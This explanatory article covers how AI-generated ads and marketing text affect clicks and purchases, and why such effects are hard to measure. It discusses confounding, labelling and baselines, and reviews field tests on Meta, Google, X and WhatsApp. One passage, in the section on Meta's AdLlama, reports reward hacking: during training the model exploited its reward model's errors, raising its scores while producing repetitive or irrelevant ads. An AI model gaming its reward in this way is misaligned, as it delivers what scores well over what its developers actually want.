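# Effects of AI-Generated Content on Consumer Decisions and the Problems of Measuring Them

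## AI-generated marketing content and what it means to cause a purchase

AI-generated marketing content is text, images, video or conversation made wholly or largely by a generative AI model to promote or sell something. Such a model is a program that has learned patterns from huge collections of writing, pictures or sound and can make new material of the same sort on request. A marketer describes what she wants, or uploads a photograph of the product, and gets a draft back. *Generative AI in Marketing*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, lists product descriptions, social-media posts, visuals and advertising messages among the things companies can now make in minutes rather than hours or days. The online advertising trade body IAB (2026) adds synthetic voiceovers and video avatars.

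The term "AI-generated marketing content" is defined somewhat loosely. *Value-dependent and empathy-mediated* (2026), a study of how customers engage with such content, also includes content that AI only helped create. Content that a person made and a model then altered, for example by replacing a photo's background, is better classed separately as AI-edited content.

A hypothetical company that sells a $60 backpack can illustrate the main forms of AI-generated marketing content. Its ad uses a generated image of the bag on a wet mountain path. The text above the image reads, "Carries your laptop, your lunch and a rain jacket. Weighs less than the laptop." The web shop describes the product as a "22-litre backpack in recycled nylon, with a padded sleeve for laptops up to 15 inches." On social media the company posts, "Three days, one bag. What would you leave at home?" The shop's chatbot also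 produces marketing content, although its replies read as advice. When a shopper asks whether the bag fits under an airline seat, the chatbot replies that the bag fits if the front pocket is empty, and recommends a smaller model for budget airlines.

Coca-Cola made its "Masterpiece" campaign with the image generator Stable Diffusion and OpenAI technology, according to *Value-dependent and empathy-mediated*. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) describes a tool that makes ad images from an advertiser's existing videos, and a chatbot that Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, runs on Meta's WhatsApp. Customers can choose a vehicle and pay for it in one conversation with the chatbot, and returning customers can book in as few as three messages.

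Advertising platforms also use AI to decide which ad to show, to whom and at what price, and this use is often confused with AI-generated advertising. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, calls it "back-office" AI and distinguishes it from the generative AI that makes the ads. Gartner predicts that more than 70% of the world's ad spending will flow through AI-influenced platforms by 2028, but this prediction is about back-office AI, so the spending can include ads made without generative AI.

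Content creation was the most common use of AI in marketing among US companies surveyed in January 2026 for The CMO Survey's *Marketing Contracts Under Economic Pressure Despite Growing Value and AI Gains* (2026). Of the 188 marketing leaders who said how their company uses AI in marketing, 73.9% selected it. Companies used generative AI 22.4% of the time on average, up from 7.0% in 2024 according to The CMO Survey's *Highlights and Insights Report* (2026), though 22 of 187 leaders answered zero. These numbers are rough. Only 14.6% of the leaders approached took part, and more than half of the answers on generative AI were 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30%, which suggests that people were estimating. Smaller firms use AI as well. Meta said in July 2026 that 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads, though that figure counts a business even if it makes very few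 of its ads with the tool.

So a great many companies make this content, and making it is quick. Whether it changes what people buy is another matter.

### From seeing an ad to keeping the product

Hannah, an invented shopper, is scrolling through her phone when a backpack ad appears. Advertisers call each showing of an ad an impression, and each tap on it a click. The first common measure, click-through rate, is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of 5 clicks on 100 impressions, which is a rate of 5%. If Hannah is the only person who sees the ad, and she scrolls past it three times before tapping it on the fourth, the rate is 25% even though everyone who saw the ad clicked on it, because the rate is calculated per impression rather than per person.

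On social media, Hannah may also like, comment on or share the post. Researchers call these acts engagement. They are easy to count, and none of them costs her money.

The click takes her to the shop's page, where she reads the description and perhaps asks the chatbot about airline seats before deciding whether to buy. Conversion rate is the share of people who buy, measured either among everyone who was shown the content or only among those who clicked on it. Content can raise one of these rates while lowering the other, so a conversion rate means little unless the reader knows which group it covers.

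Many researchers have no access to a shop's sales records, so they show people an ad in an online survey and ask how likely they would be to buy the product, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. This measures purchase intention, which is what people say they would do, and someone who answers 6 may never buy the product.

Suppose she does buy the bag. When it arrives a week later, the nylon is thinner than it looked in the picture, or the bag was described as waterproof and isn't. She sends it back. A company that counts only sales at the checkout will miss the return rate, which is the share of purchases that buyers return.

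The point on this path where counting stops matters a good deal. In the made-up figures below, the backpack company shows each of two ads once to 10,000 people.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 400 |
| Click-through rate | 2% | 4% |
| Purchases | 10 | 12 |
| Conversion rate, of those who clicked | 5% | 3% |
| Conversion rate, of those shown the ad | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Bags returned | 1 | 4 |
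| Bags kept | 9 | 8 |

Ad B does better on clicks and on conversion among everyone who saw it, while Ad A does better on conversion among those who clicked and comes out one bag ahead after returns. All four results are correct, so an analyst who prefers either ad can cite an accurate number in its favour, which is a good reason to choose the measure before the test begins.

### What the same shopper would have done

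The CMO Survey also asked marketing leaders what percentage improvement in sales productivity their company had experienced when using AI. To answer properly, a leader would need to know what the company would have sold over the same months without AI, which nobody knows.

To say that the AI-made ad caused Hannah to buy the backpack is to compare what she did after seeing it with what she would have done at the same moment if the company had shown her something else. Every causal claim involves a comparison of this kind. Statisticians call the two results her potential outcomes. The ad caused the purchase if she buys in the first case but not in the second, and it made no difference if she buys in both.

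Only one of the two ever happens. Showing Hannah the other ad next week doesn't help much, because by then she has already seen the first one and may own a backpack. Comparing this month's sales with last month's has the same weakness, since the weather, prices and holidays have changed along with the ad. Researchers therefore can't measure the effect on a single shopper, but they can estimate the average effect over many shoppers by comparing groups who saw different things.

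With invented shoppers, we can write down both potential outcomes. The table below does this for Hannah and seven others and shows two ways of deciding who sees which ad.

| Shopper | Bought from the company before? | Buys after the AI-made ad? | Buys after the human-made ad? | Ad by random draw | Ad by company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piotr | yes | yes | yes | AI | human |
| Joan | yes | yes | yes | human | human |
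| Malik | yes | yes | no | AI | human |
| Rosa | yes | no | yes | human | human |
| Hannah | no | yes | no | AI | AI |
| Ted | no | yes | no | human | AI |
| Ingrid | no | no | no | AI | AI |
| Wen | no | no | no | human | AI |

Five of the eight shoppers would buy if they all saw the AI-made ad, and three would buy if they all saw the human-made one. The true average effect of the AI-made ad, compared with the human-made ad, is therefore two extra buyers in eight, or 25 percentage points. Real effects are far smaller than an example with only eight shoppers can show. The effect also differs between shoppers, because Malik, Hannah and Ted would buy only after seeing the AI-made ad, Rosa would buy only after seeing the human-made one, and the other four would do the same thing either way.

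A real researcher sees only one outcome per person. Suppose she assigns the ads by lot, with the result shown in the fifth column. Of the four people who see the AI-made ad, Piotr, Malik and Hannah buy, or 75%. Of the four who see the human-made ad, Joan and Rosa buy, or 50%. The difference is 25 percentage points, which is the correct answer, and she reached it without knowing anyone's second outcome.

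In random assignment, chance decides which content each person sees, rather than the shopper, the company or an algorithm. It works because it doesn't favour keen buyers. Past customers, people with money to spare and people whose old bag has just torn are all as likely to land in one group as in the other, whether or not anyone recorded these things.

The draw above was also somewhat lucky. Of the 70 ways to pick four shoppers out of eight, 26 give the correct answer of 25 points, and 12 give an answer 50 points too high or too low. The average over all 70 is exactly right, and large misses become rare as the groups grow. Sample size therefore matters a lot for purchases, because few people buy after any given ad. In the earlier table, ads A and B differed by two purchases among 20,000 people, a gap that luck alone could easily produce.

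In the last column, the company chooses who sees each ad. It shows the AI-made ad to strangers and the familiar human-made ad to past customers. Two of the four strangers buy (Hannah and Ted), as do three of the four past customers (Piotr, Joan and Rosa). The AI-made ad therefore appears to lower the purchase rate by 25 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 25. If the company had swapped the ads, three of the four past customers and none of the strangers would have bought, and the AI-made ad would have appeared to raise the rate by 75 points.

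Previous purchases are a confounder, meaning that they affect both which content people see and what they do, so their influence can be mistaken for an effect of the content. When a confounder is recorded, an analyst can sometimes remove its influence by comparing past customers only with each other, and people who haven't bought before only with each other. That fails here because no past customer saw the AI-made ad, so past customers who didn't see it have nobody to be compared with. Often the confounder isn't recorded. A spreadsheet of ads and sales won't show whether a company used AI for the products it cares least about, or whether only its more ambitious staff took up the new tools.

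Random assignment makes the two groups similar overall, but it doesn't make the people who click in each group similar. If one ad attracts twice as many casual browsers, its conversion rate among clickers will drop even if the company loses no sales, so the sound comparison is between everyone assigned to one ad and everyone assigned to the other. Random assignment also has to determine which ad people actually see. On advertising platforms it often doesn't, because the platform's algorithm can show different ads to different kinds of people even during a test, a problem known as divergent delivery.

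### Four questions for any study

A study of whether AI-generated content leads people to buy must specify what the content is compared with, who sees it, and how its effect is measured. It must also estimate what those people would have bought anyway.

The baseline, meaning whatever the AI content is compared with, can reverse the result. Coca-Cola's alternative to an AI-made film is presumably a film made by an expensive agency. For many of the small businesses that use Meta's tools, the alternative may be a phone snapshot or no new picture at all. The same AI image could do worse than the agency's work and better than the snapshot, and both results would be correct. The AI content varies just as much, from a picture that a designer picked out of fifty attempts to mass-produced, low-quality "AI slop".

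The average effect of AI-generated content depends on who sees it. Among the four past customers in the table, the AI-made ad has no net effect, because it leads Malik to buy and Rosa not to. Among the four strangers, it raises the purchase rate by 50 percentage points. Studies of the two groups would get different results, and a company could learn little about one group from a study of the other.

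A study's evidence reaches only as far along Hannah's path as the outcome it measures. A finding about clicks may also hold for purchases, but ads A and B show how it can fail to. A high score for purchase intention is even further from someone buying and keeping a bag.

Sales reports tend to leave out whether customers would have bought the product anyway. In the random draw, three of the four people who saw the AI-made ad bought the backpack. The company would naturally credit the ad with all three sales, even though Piotr would also have bought the backpack after seeing the human-made ad. He might have bought it without seeing any ad, but we can't tell from the table because it has no column for shoppers who saw nothing. To find the incremental sales, those that would not have happened without the content, the company needs another group of people who are not shown the ad.

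## Content made by AI, content that looks like AI and content labelled as AI

A headline such as "Shoppers turn away from AI ads" could describe three different findings. Shoppers may respond less to pictures made by AI, even if they never think about where the pictures came from. They may respond less to any picture they believe is AI-made, including some that a photographer took. Or they may like a picture until they read the label "made with AI". A better image generator might make shoppers less likely to suspect that a picture is AI-made, but it would not reduce their dislike of the label.

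Each of these can be true or false of a given image, which makes eight cases. The examples are pictures for the backpack ad.

| Case | Made by AI? | Looks like AI? | Labelled as AI? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Generated image in garish colours, with a label |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | The same image without the label |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | Generated image that passes for a photo, with a label |
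| 4 | yes | no | no | The same image without the label |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | Heavily retouched photo with a false label |
| 6 | no | yes | no | The same photo without the label |
| 7 | no | no | yes | Ordinary photo with a false label |
| 8 | no | no | no | The same photo without the label |

Whether an image looks like AI depends on its viewers as well as on the image. Researchers call this perceived artificiality and measure it by asking people to guess whether an image is AI-made. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) found that raters judged about a quarter of the human-made images in a set of real display ads to be AI-made. False labels are mostly a research tool. By labelling an ordinary photo as AI-made, researchers can change what viewers believe about it without changing the photo itself.

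A comparison isolates one of the three questions only if the cases differ in a single column.

| What researchers compare | Cases | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images and photos that all pass for photos, without labels | 4 and 8 | The maker |
| Generated images that do and don't look generated, without labels | 2 and 4 | The look |
| One generated image with and without a label | 3 and 4, or 1 and 2 | The label |
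| One photo with and without a false label | 7 and 8, or 5 and 6 | The label |
| AI ads and human-made ads in an ordinary live test | a mix of 2 and 4, against a mix of 6 and 8 | The maker and often the look |
| Labelled AI ads and unlabelled human-made ads | 1 or 3, against 8 | The maker, the label and perhaps the look |

Press reports can obscure the last comparison. The technology news site The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* attributes the whole drop to disclosure, although the field test behind that figure compared labelled AI ads with unlabelled human-made ones. The label may well explain most of the drop, but the images also differed.

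Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, separated the effect of how a picture was made from the effect of its label by varying both. They took stock photographs of 12 people and used an app, Remini, to generate a new portrait of each. In December 2023 they showed 817 American adults three portraits each, with captions crediting either an AI tool or a photography agency. They paired captions with kinds of picture at random, so about half the participants read false captions. On a seven-point scale of photo quality, the generated portraits scored 0.21 points higher than the real ones, and the AI caption lowered scores by 0.15. Comparing only correctly captioned pictures would have shown a gap of about 0.06 points, and the researchers might have concluded that AI made no difference. The effect sizes may not carry over to ads, because the study used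 profile pictures, but the same design would work for ads.

### Hard cases

The tables treat "made by AI" as a yes-or-no matter, but much real content is only partly made by AI. Suppose the company photographs its backpack in the warehouse and uses a model to replace the shelves with a mountain path. The result is AI-edited content, with a real bag against a generated background. Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, found that ads created by AI outperformed human experts' ads, while ads that AI had only modified did not. Averaging the two kinds together as "AI ads" would have hidden this difference.

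An AI draft that a person rewrites is harder to classify. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?*, sorted persuasive copy by production method. Consultants wrote some of it alone, ChatGPT wrote some alone, and for the rest one wrote a draft and the other finished it. Consultants who received ChatGPT's draft could edit it or just take inspiration from it, so the finished text might contain none of the model's phrasing. Whether such copy is still "largely" the work of AI depends on how much of the draft survives. Sorting by production method avoids having to judge this for each text, but it puts rather different texts in the same category.

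If a designer generates 50 images and picks one, the picture is AI-made, since a model produced all of it, but its test result depends on both the model and the designer's choice. If the typical image would get a click-through rate of 0.6% and the designer's pick gets 0.9%, a company that posts the first image it generates shouldn't expect 0.9%. Long and colleagues also chose among Remini's outputs, keeping portraits that looked realistic enough for an ordinary person to accept. Photographers throw away most of their shots too, so this kind of selection doesn't make a comparison unfair, but researchers should report how many images each side had to choose from.

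### What the AI content replaces

A reported effect means little without its baseline, because a different baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the generated backpack picture gets a click-through rate of 0.8%, an agency's photograph 1.0% and a phone snapshot 0.5%. "AI images raise clicks by 60%" would be an accurate summary of a test against snapshots but bad advice for a company that uses agency photographs, which would lose a fifth of its clicks by switching.

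The baseline also determines which claims a result can support. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a release from the publisher of the journal *Marketing Science*, reports that an AI system beat both human designers and another AI model tuned only for aesthetics. The first comparison is between AI and people, while the second is about how to build such a system and would be just as interesting if both models had lost to the designers.

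### Everything else that changes

Even with a sensible baseline, content made by AI differs from human-made content in several ways at once. Exner and colleagues measured the visual features of 460 generated images and 1,291 human-made ones from ads on the platform Taboola. The generated images were more colourful, warmer, darker and higher in contrast, and they were less likely to display text or a small or medium-sized face. If images like these draw more clicks, the colour may be responsible, and a photographer could get the same colour by editing a photo.

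When content is unlabelled, AI authorship can affect consumers only through features of the content itself, such as colour, faces and composition. An analyst who controlled for all such features would have no effect of authorship left to find. The political scientists Fong and Grimmer make a similar point in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, where they note that an author's intentions affect readers only through what ends up in the text. If a generated picture matched a photograph pixel for pixel, and viewers knew nothing of its origin, they would have no way to respond to it differently.

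Whether to adjust for colour depends on what the company wants to know. If it is deciding whether to use a particular image generator, adjusting for colour removes part of the effect it wants to measure, because the generator produces the colours too. If it wants to know why the images work, or whether next year's generator will do as well, it has to separate the effect of colour from the effects of the images' other features. The images from Exner and colleagues came from Stable Diffusion 2 in the summer of 2023, and a newer model will produce images with a different combination of features.

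An AI-like appearance also combines several features, because making an image look more artificial requires altering it. Labels are much easier to study because a researcher can add one without changing the image.

### Why one pair of ads is not enough

Many tests compare one AI ad with one human-made ad. Exner and colleagues argue that AI and human ads vary so much in quality that either kind could perform better, depending on which pair a researcher chooses.

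Suppose AI images raise click-through rates by 0.1 percentage points on average compared with human-made images, but the difference varies from pair to pair along a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 points. The human-made image then wins in about 42% of pairs. A company that shows one pair to ten million people will learn very precisely how those two ads compare, but it still has a 42% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion about AI images in general. It can reduce that risk by testing more pairs, but not by adding viewers. The chance that the average points the wrong way falls to about 16% with 25 pairs and about 2% with 100.

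Researchers often neglect this. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments, and in 97% of the survey experiments each condition had only one text. Long and colleagues did better by treating their 12 faces as a sample from a larger population, so that their margins of error reflected differences between faces as well as between participants.

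### Isolating one attribute

Fong and Grimmer call an attribute such as tone or topic a latent treatment, meaning that a researcher can change it only by changing the text. Suppose the backpack company wants to know whether mentioning the bag's weight sells more bags. It writes one ad that mentions the weight and one that doesn't, and randomly assigns shoppers to them. Randomisation makes the two groups of shoppers comparable, but the ad that mentions the weight may also be longer or funnier than the other.

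To credit the difference to the attribute, Fong and Grimmer need four assumptions:

1. Each person's response depends only on the text that person sees.
2. Chance, or something equivalent to it, decides who sees which text.
3. The attribute and some set of other features together account for the average response, and every combination of those other features occurs both with and without the attribute.
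4. Either the other features are unrelated to the attribute, or they don't affect the response.

An ordinary experiment satisfies the second assumption but does not guarantee the fourth. Fong and Grimmer use hypothetical campaign ads to show the bias that results when the fourth fails. Negative ads lower turnout from 50% to 39% if they discuss policy and from 40% to 35% if they don't. Half of all the ads discuss policy, so the true average effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. But only a quarter of the negative ads discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the others. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore gives a fall of 10.7 points, because it attributes to negativity some of the fall caused by leaving policy out.

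Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of each message. In December 2019 they tested whether Americans would be more willing to support protesters in Hong Kong after reading about an earlier US commitment to the territory. They wrote 100 versions of the passage about the commitment and combined them at random with other arguments. The passage raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale among 1,983 people, and by 2.7 points in a repeat with 2,072 people in October 2020. The passage often mentioned dates, which might have influenced readers on their own. Because the versions varied, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for dates without a new experiment, and the effects were then 4.7 and 2.5 points.

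Researchers who don't know in advance which attributes matter can use software to search for them. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, warn against using the same data to find these attributes and estimate their effects, since the software may pick up flukes. They recommend splitting the data, using one part for the search and the other for the estimate.

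Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a language model to adjust for text features that nobody thought to measure. They have an open model, Llama 3, write the texts or repeat existing ones word for word. They save the model's internal representation of each text, a long list of numbers that encodes it, and show the texts to randomly chosen people. They then train a second program to reduce these numbers to a summary of whatever predicts people's responses apart from the attribute of interest. Adjusting for this summary should remove the influence of the other features.

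The method depends on separability, meaning that the attribute can be changed without changing the other influential features. Imai and Nakamura tested this on 4,000 generated biographies of politicians, using invented responses so that they knew the true effect. When the attribute was a military background and the other features were quite different, the method was accurate and beat two older ones. When the attribute and a confounding topic shared many of the same words, every method did badly. If the program can predict almost perfectly from the other features whether a text has the attribute, this is a warning sign that the two may not be separable.

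They also reanalysed real voters' ratings of congressional candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. A military background raised ratings by 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. The older methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 for the same data. Nobody knows the true effect, but 46 points is hard to believe. In an extension, Imai and Nakamura allow for readers who perceive the same attribute differently. This would matter for perceived artificiality, because people who suspect AI everywhere may also rarely click on ads. Because every text passes through a language model, the method can show which attributes of a text affect readers' responses, but not whether AI copy is more effective than human copy.

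### Matched pairs of images

Companies often have data only from their past posts, not from experiments. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) develops a method for this situation, DICE-DML, and uses it to estimate how the skin tone of the person pictured affects likes on Instagram.

They start from double machine learning, which works with leftovers. One program predicts a post's likes from the rest of the image, such as the lighting and background. Another predicts from the same information whether the person has darker skin. Subtracting each prediction from the actual value leaves *y*, the unexplained part of the likes, and *t*, the unexplained part of skin tone. The estimated effect, summed over all posts, is

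Σ(*t* × *y*) / Σ(*t*²).

The software that turns an image into numbers records skin tone along with everything else, so the variables meant as controls contain the feature under study. Liu and colleagues call this problem visual treatment leakage.

To remove it, Liu and colleagues made a twin of every photo with lighter or darker skin and nearly everything else unchanged. They call the twins deepfakes, although they made them by adjusting colours and not with a generative model. Any difference between the numbers for a photo and its twin must come mainly from skin tone. They trained a program to make the two sets of numbers as alike as possible, then subtracted most of the remaining difference. The twins were used only to train this program; no Instagram user saw them, and all the likes came from real posts.

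In simulations with known effects, the typical error fell from 0.317 with standard double machine learning to 0.052, in standardised units. A plain comparison with no controls had an error of 0.168, so bad controls were worse than none. But Liu and colleagues built the leakage into the simulated data, so the results show that the method repairs the problem but don't show how severe the problem usually is.

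Liu and colleagues then analysed 232,089 posts by beauty influencers, which had 6,192 likes on average. In a plain comparison, posts with darker-skinned people had 74 more likes than the others. Standard double machine learning estimated an effect of 1,455 fewer likes, and DICE-DML estimated 522 fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the DICE-DML estimate runs from 1,070 fewer to 26 more, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers conclude that companies needn't fear a large penalty for featuring diverse models. That seems too confident, since the interval includes a loss of 1,070 likes, which is 17% of the average.

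The method also assumes that nothing outside the image affects both who appears in a post and how many likes it gets. Liu and colleagues name posting strategy, followers' demographics and Instagram's algorithm as possible exceptions, and editing the photos can't correct for any of them.

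## Tests of AI-made ads in live campaigns

To find out whether AI images draw more clicks, a company can run AI ads and human-made ads in the same campaign and count the clicks on each, rather than infer the answer from old posts. Researchers have done this on Google's and Meta's ad platforms, on X and on WhatsApp. They nearly always count clicks rather than purchases, which are much rarer.

### Generated images against professional work

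The 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues on AI-made and AI-edited ads used lab experiments and existing data. A later version, whose abstract appears in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), adds a live test of cosmetics ads with images from diffusion models. The ads ran on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post from a company that sells AI advertising software, gives the figures for the test. Ten versions of the ads received 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks. The click-through rate was 3.73% for the experts' ads and 4.44% for the wholly AI-made ads, a difference of 0.71 percentage points, or 19%. The abstract says "up to 19%", so this is probably the highest of several estimates. The AI-edited ads did not perform statistically significantly better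 than the experts' ads.

The edits included new backgrounds and new faces. The researchers think the edits failed because an editing model has to work around an existing layout, and people in the lab did find the edited ads less realistic. That explanation is plausible, but the live test can't confirm it because clicks don't show why people clicked. The results also depend on the quality of the original ad. One set of shampoo ads from the study, reproduced by The Decoder, has one human original, five edited versions and four new images. If the original were weak, it would limit all five edits and make all four new images look better by comparison.

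Letting the AI redesign the bottle as well raised clicks by roughly another 15%. The gain is of little use to a company that doesn't plan to change its bottles, because the ad would show a product that nobody can buy.

In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2024) compared seven AI-generated images with a stock photograph in ads for a provider of online marketing courses. The ads ran on Meta's platform from 27 February to 2 March 2024, all with the same text. The provider's CEO, a marketer with 25 years in the industry, chose and bought the photo, which shows two hands holding puzzle pieces against a sunset. Software turned the photo into a written description, and seven image generators each made one picture from it. Meta's testing tool couldn't take eight ads at once, so the researchers ran two tests side by side, with the stock photo in both. They spent about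 $50 on each ad.

The picture from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had a click-through rate of 0.80%, about 50% higher than the 0.53% for the stock photo in the same test. The picture cost four cents and the photo cost nine dollars. Of the other six AI pictures, those from Midjourney v6 and Imagine roughly matched the photo at 0.54%, and the remaining four fell below it, down to 0.40% for SDXL Turbo. Together, the seven AI pictures got 708 clicks on 134,885 impressions, or 0.52%, the same rate as the stock photo over its two runs. An advertiser who picked one of the seven generators at random could have expected about the same click-through rate as with the stock photo and saved about nine dollars.

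The test used only one picture per generator, so it can't show whether an ad's performance was due to the generator or to the particular picture. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 3's image did well because it shows the hands from the viewer's own perspective, so that people could imagine holding the pieces themselves, but a photographer could have taken the same picture.

Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, built their own system for an outdoor-activities company that advertises on Instagram. They trained an image model on 135,719 landscape pictures. The model represents each picture with 48 numbers for the position of the sky, trees, water and mountains, and 256 for the style. One neural network predicted a picture's click-through rate from these numbers, and a second predicted whether the company's managers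 would accept it as right for the brand. The researchers needed both networks because managers were unlikely to accept most of the pictures with the highest predicted click-through rates.

The researchers searched for good pictures over nine rounds. In each round, they chose the pictures they expected to tell them most about which ones were best, ran them as ads and updated the predictions. Click rates also vary with the season, so they adjusted for each round separately to avoid crediting the pictures with a seasonal rise in clicks.

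In the final comparison, according to INFORMS, the system's images averaged a click-through rate of 0.98%, 51% higher than a professional designer's 0.65%. Their rates also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points against the designer's 0.31. The other AI model, whose only goal was beauty, averaged 0.78%, but its results varied the most. That model had no click data and was still 20% ahead of the designer, so the rest of the system's lead presumably came from its click data. A designer who could study nine rounds of results might have closed part of the gap.

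Eighteen months later, in a busy booking season, the company ran the system's images again without retraining it. They averaged 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign. INFORMS presents this as confirmation that the learned signals last. But the lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%. Both the season and the human-made ads had changed, so it's hard to say whether the system had become outdated or the human-made ads had improved.

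*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the test with by far the most impressions. People made ads either with another person or with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers ran the ads on X for 20 days. The ads received 4,932,373 impressions and 7,546 clicks, and those from the two kinds of team did not differ in click-through rate, cost per click or how long people viewed them. An AI model that judged the ads had predicted more clicks for those from the human-AI teams, which the researchers note is hardly surprising because GPT-4o had helped to make them.

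### Personalised video on WhatsApp

In all of these tests, the platform's delivery system influenced who saw which ad, so the differences in results may be partly due to differences in audience. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*, avoided this problem by sending messages directly to people. Working with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products, they randomly divided 21,328 of its customers into three groups and sent each group a different kind of ad on WhatsApp.

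The first group got a video in which the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and talked about their own purchases. Someone who had bought dishwashing liquid, for instance, heard about a new range of cleaning sheets. An AI model turned 10 to 15 minutes of recorded video of the ambassador into a digital double and matched its voice and lips to each script. The retailer's marketing team controlled the wording. The second group got a personalised image with text, the usual format on WhatsApp, and the third group all got the same video.

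*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that the AI videos had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised images and 6.5 points higher than the generic video. *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal* (Zaino) gives the same results as 9.4% and 6.5%, which would be far smaller effects. If 10% of people click on the image, a rise of 9.4 percentage points brings the rate to 19.4%, but a rise of 9.4% brings it only to about 10.9%.

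No customer in the experiment received a personalised video recorded by a human, so the result can't show whether the digital double was better or worse than the real ambassador. It shows the effect of a format that would be too expensive without AI. The researchers roughly estimate that 100,000 such videos would cost $220,000 with AI, including the ambassador's fee, and $12 million without AI. Each customer received only one message, and the gain may not last, because a talking video that addresses customers by name becomes less striking with repetition.

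### How Meta trained a model on clicks

Advertisers who use Meta's Text Generation tool type in an ad, and a language model suggests other wordings. They can run up to five versions, edit the suggestions or ignore them. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a version of Llama 2, its small open model, that it had trained to imitate selected examples of rewritten ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, took an improved version of this model and trained it further on people's clicks to make AdLlama, which they describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

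The researchers used older ads for which advertisers had written several texts by hand and run them with the same image and target audience. Differences in clicks between texts for the same ad can be attributed to the text much more safely than differences between separate ads. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions, and formed about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other.

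From these pairs they trained a reward model, a program that gives any ad text a score *r*. It assumes that the chance of text 1 beating text 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded winners as closely as possible. The researchers also tried to predict click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what the tool has to do.

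On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy is low partly because the recorded winner isn't always the better text. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 impressions bring about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so chance determines the recorded winner in many close pairs.

Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The model rewrote an ad, the reward model scored the new text, and the training algorithm nudged the model towards texts with high scores. More exactly, it looked for the model that maximises the average value of

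*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × drift − α × length(*y*),

where *x* is the original ad, *y* is the new text, and α and β set how much the two penalties count. Drift (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for different wordings have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text it could already write. The researchers added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to produce ads that were too long. With made-up numbers, a text that scores 1.5 but loses 0.3 for drift and 0.4 for length ends up with 0.8, behind a shorter one that scores 1.4 and loses 0.2 for each.

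Even with the penalties, after a certain point in training the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, because the model had started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on other data.

A test from 16 February to 25 April 2024 compared AdLlama with the imitation model among 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Each advertiser's tool was randomly assigned to run on one of the two models. After adjustment for advertisers' past results and other characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up about 3% of the time. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence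 interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be tiny or twice as large as reported. The unadjusted rates were 3.04% with the imitation model and 3.44% with AdLlama, a gap of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions better. The extra versions could also account for some of the 6.7% gain, because Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. An advertiser who enters four versions may therefore get more clicks than one who enters three, even if no single text is any better.

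Both groups in the trial had an AI tool, so the results show that training on clicks improved Meta's model, but not whether AI text performs better than human text.

### Searching among fifty versions

A company can't trust a reward model that is right only 57% of the time to choose an ad, but it can use such a model to decide which ads to test. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026; a different Lee from the one behind the cosmetics ads) did this at Meta in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. Their main test used 50 versions of a promotional email rather than ads, and they counted how many recipients opened it.

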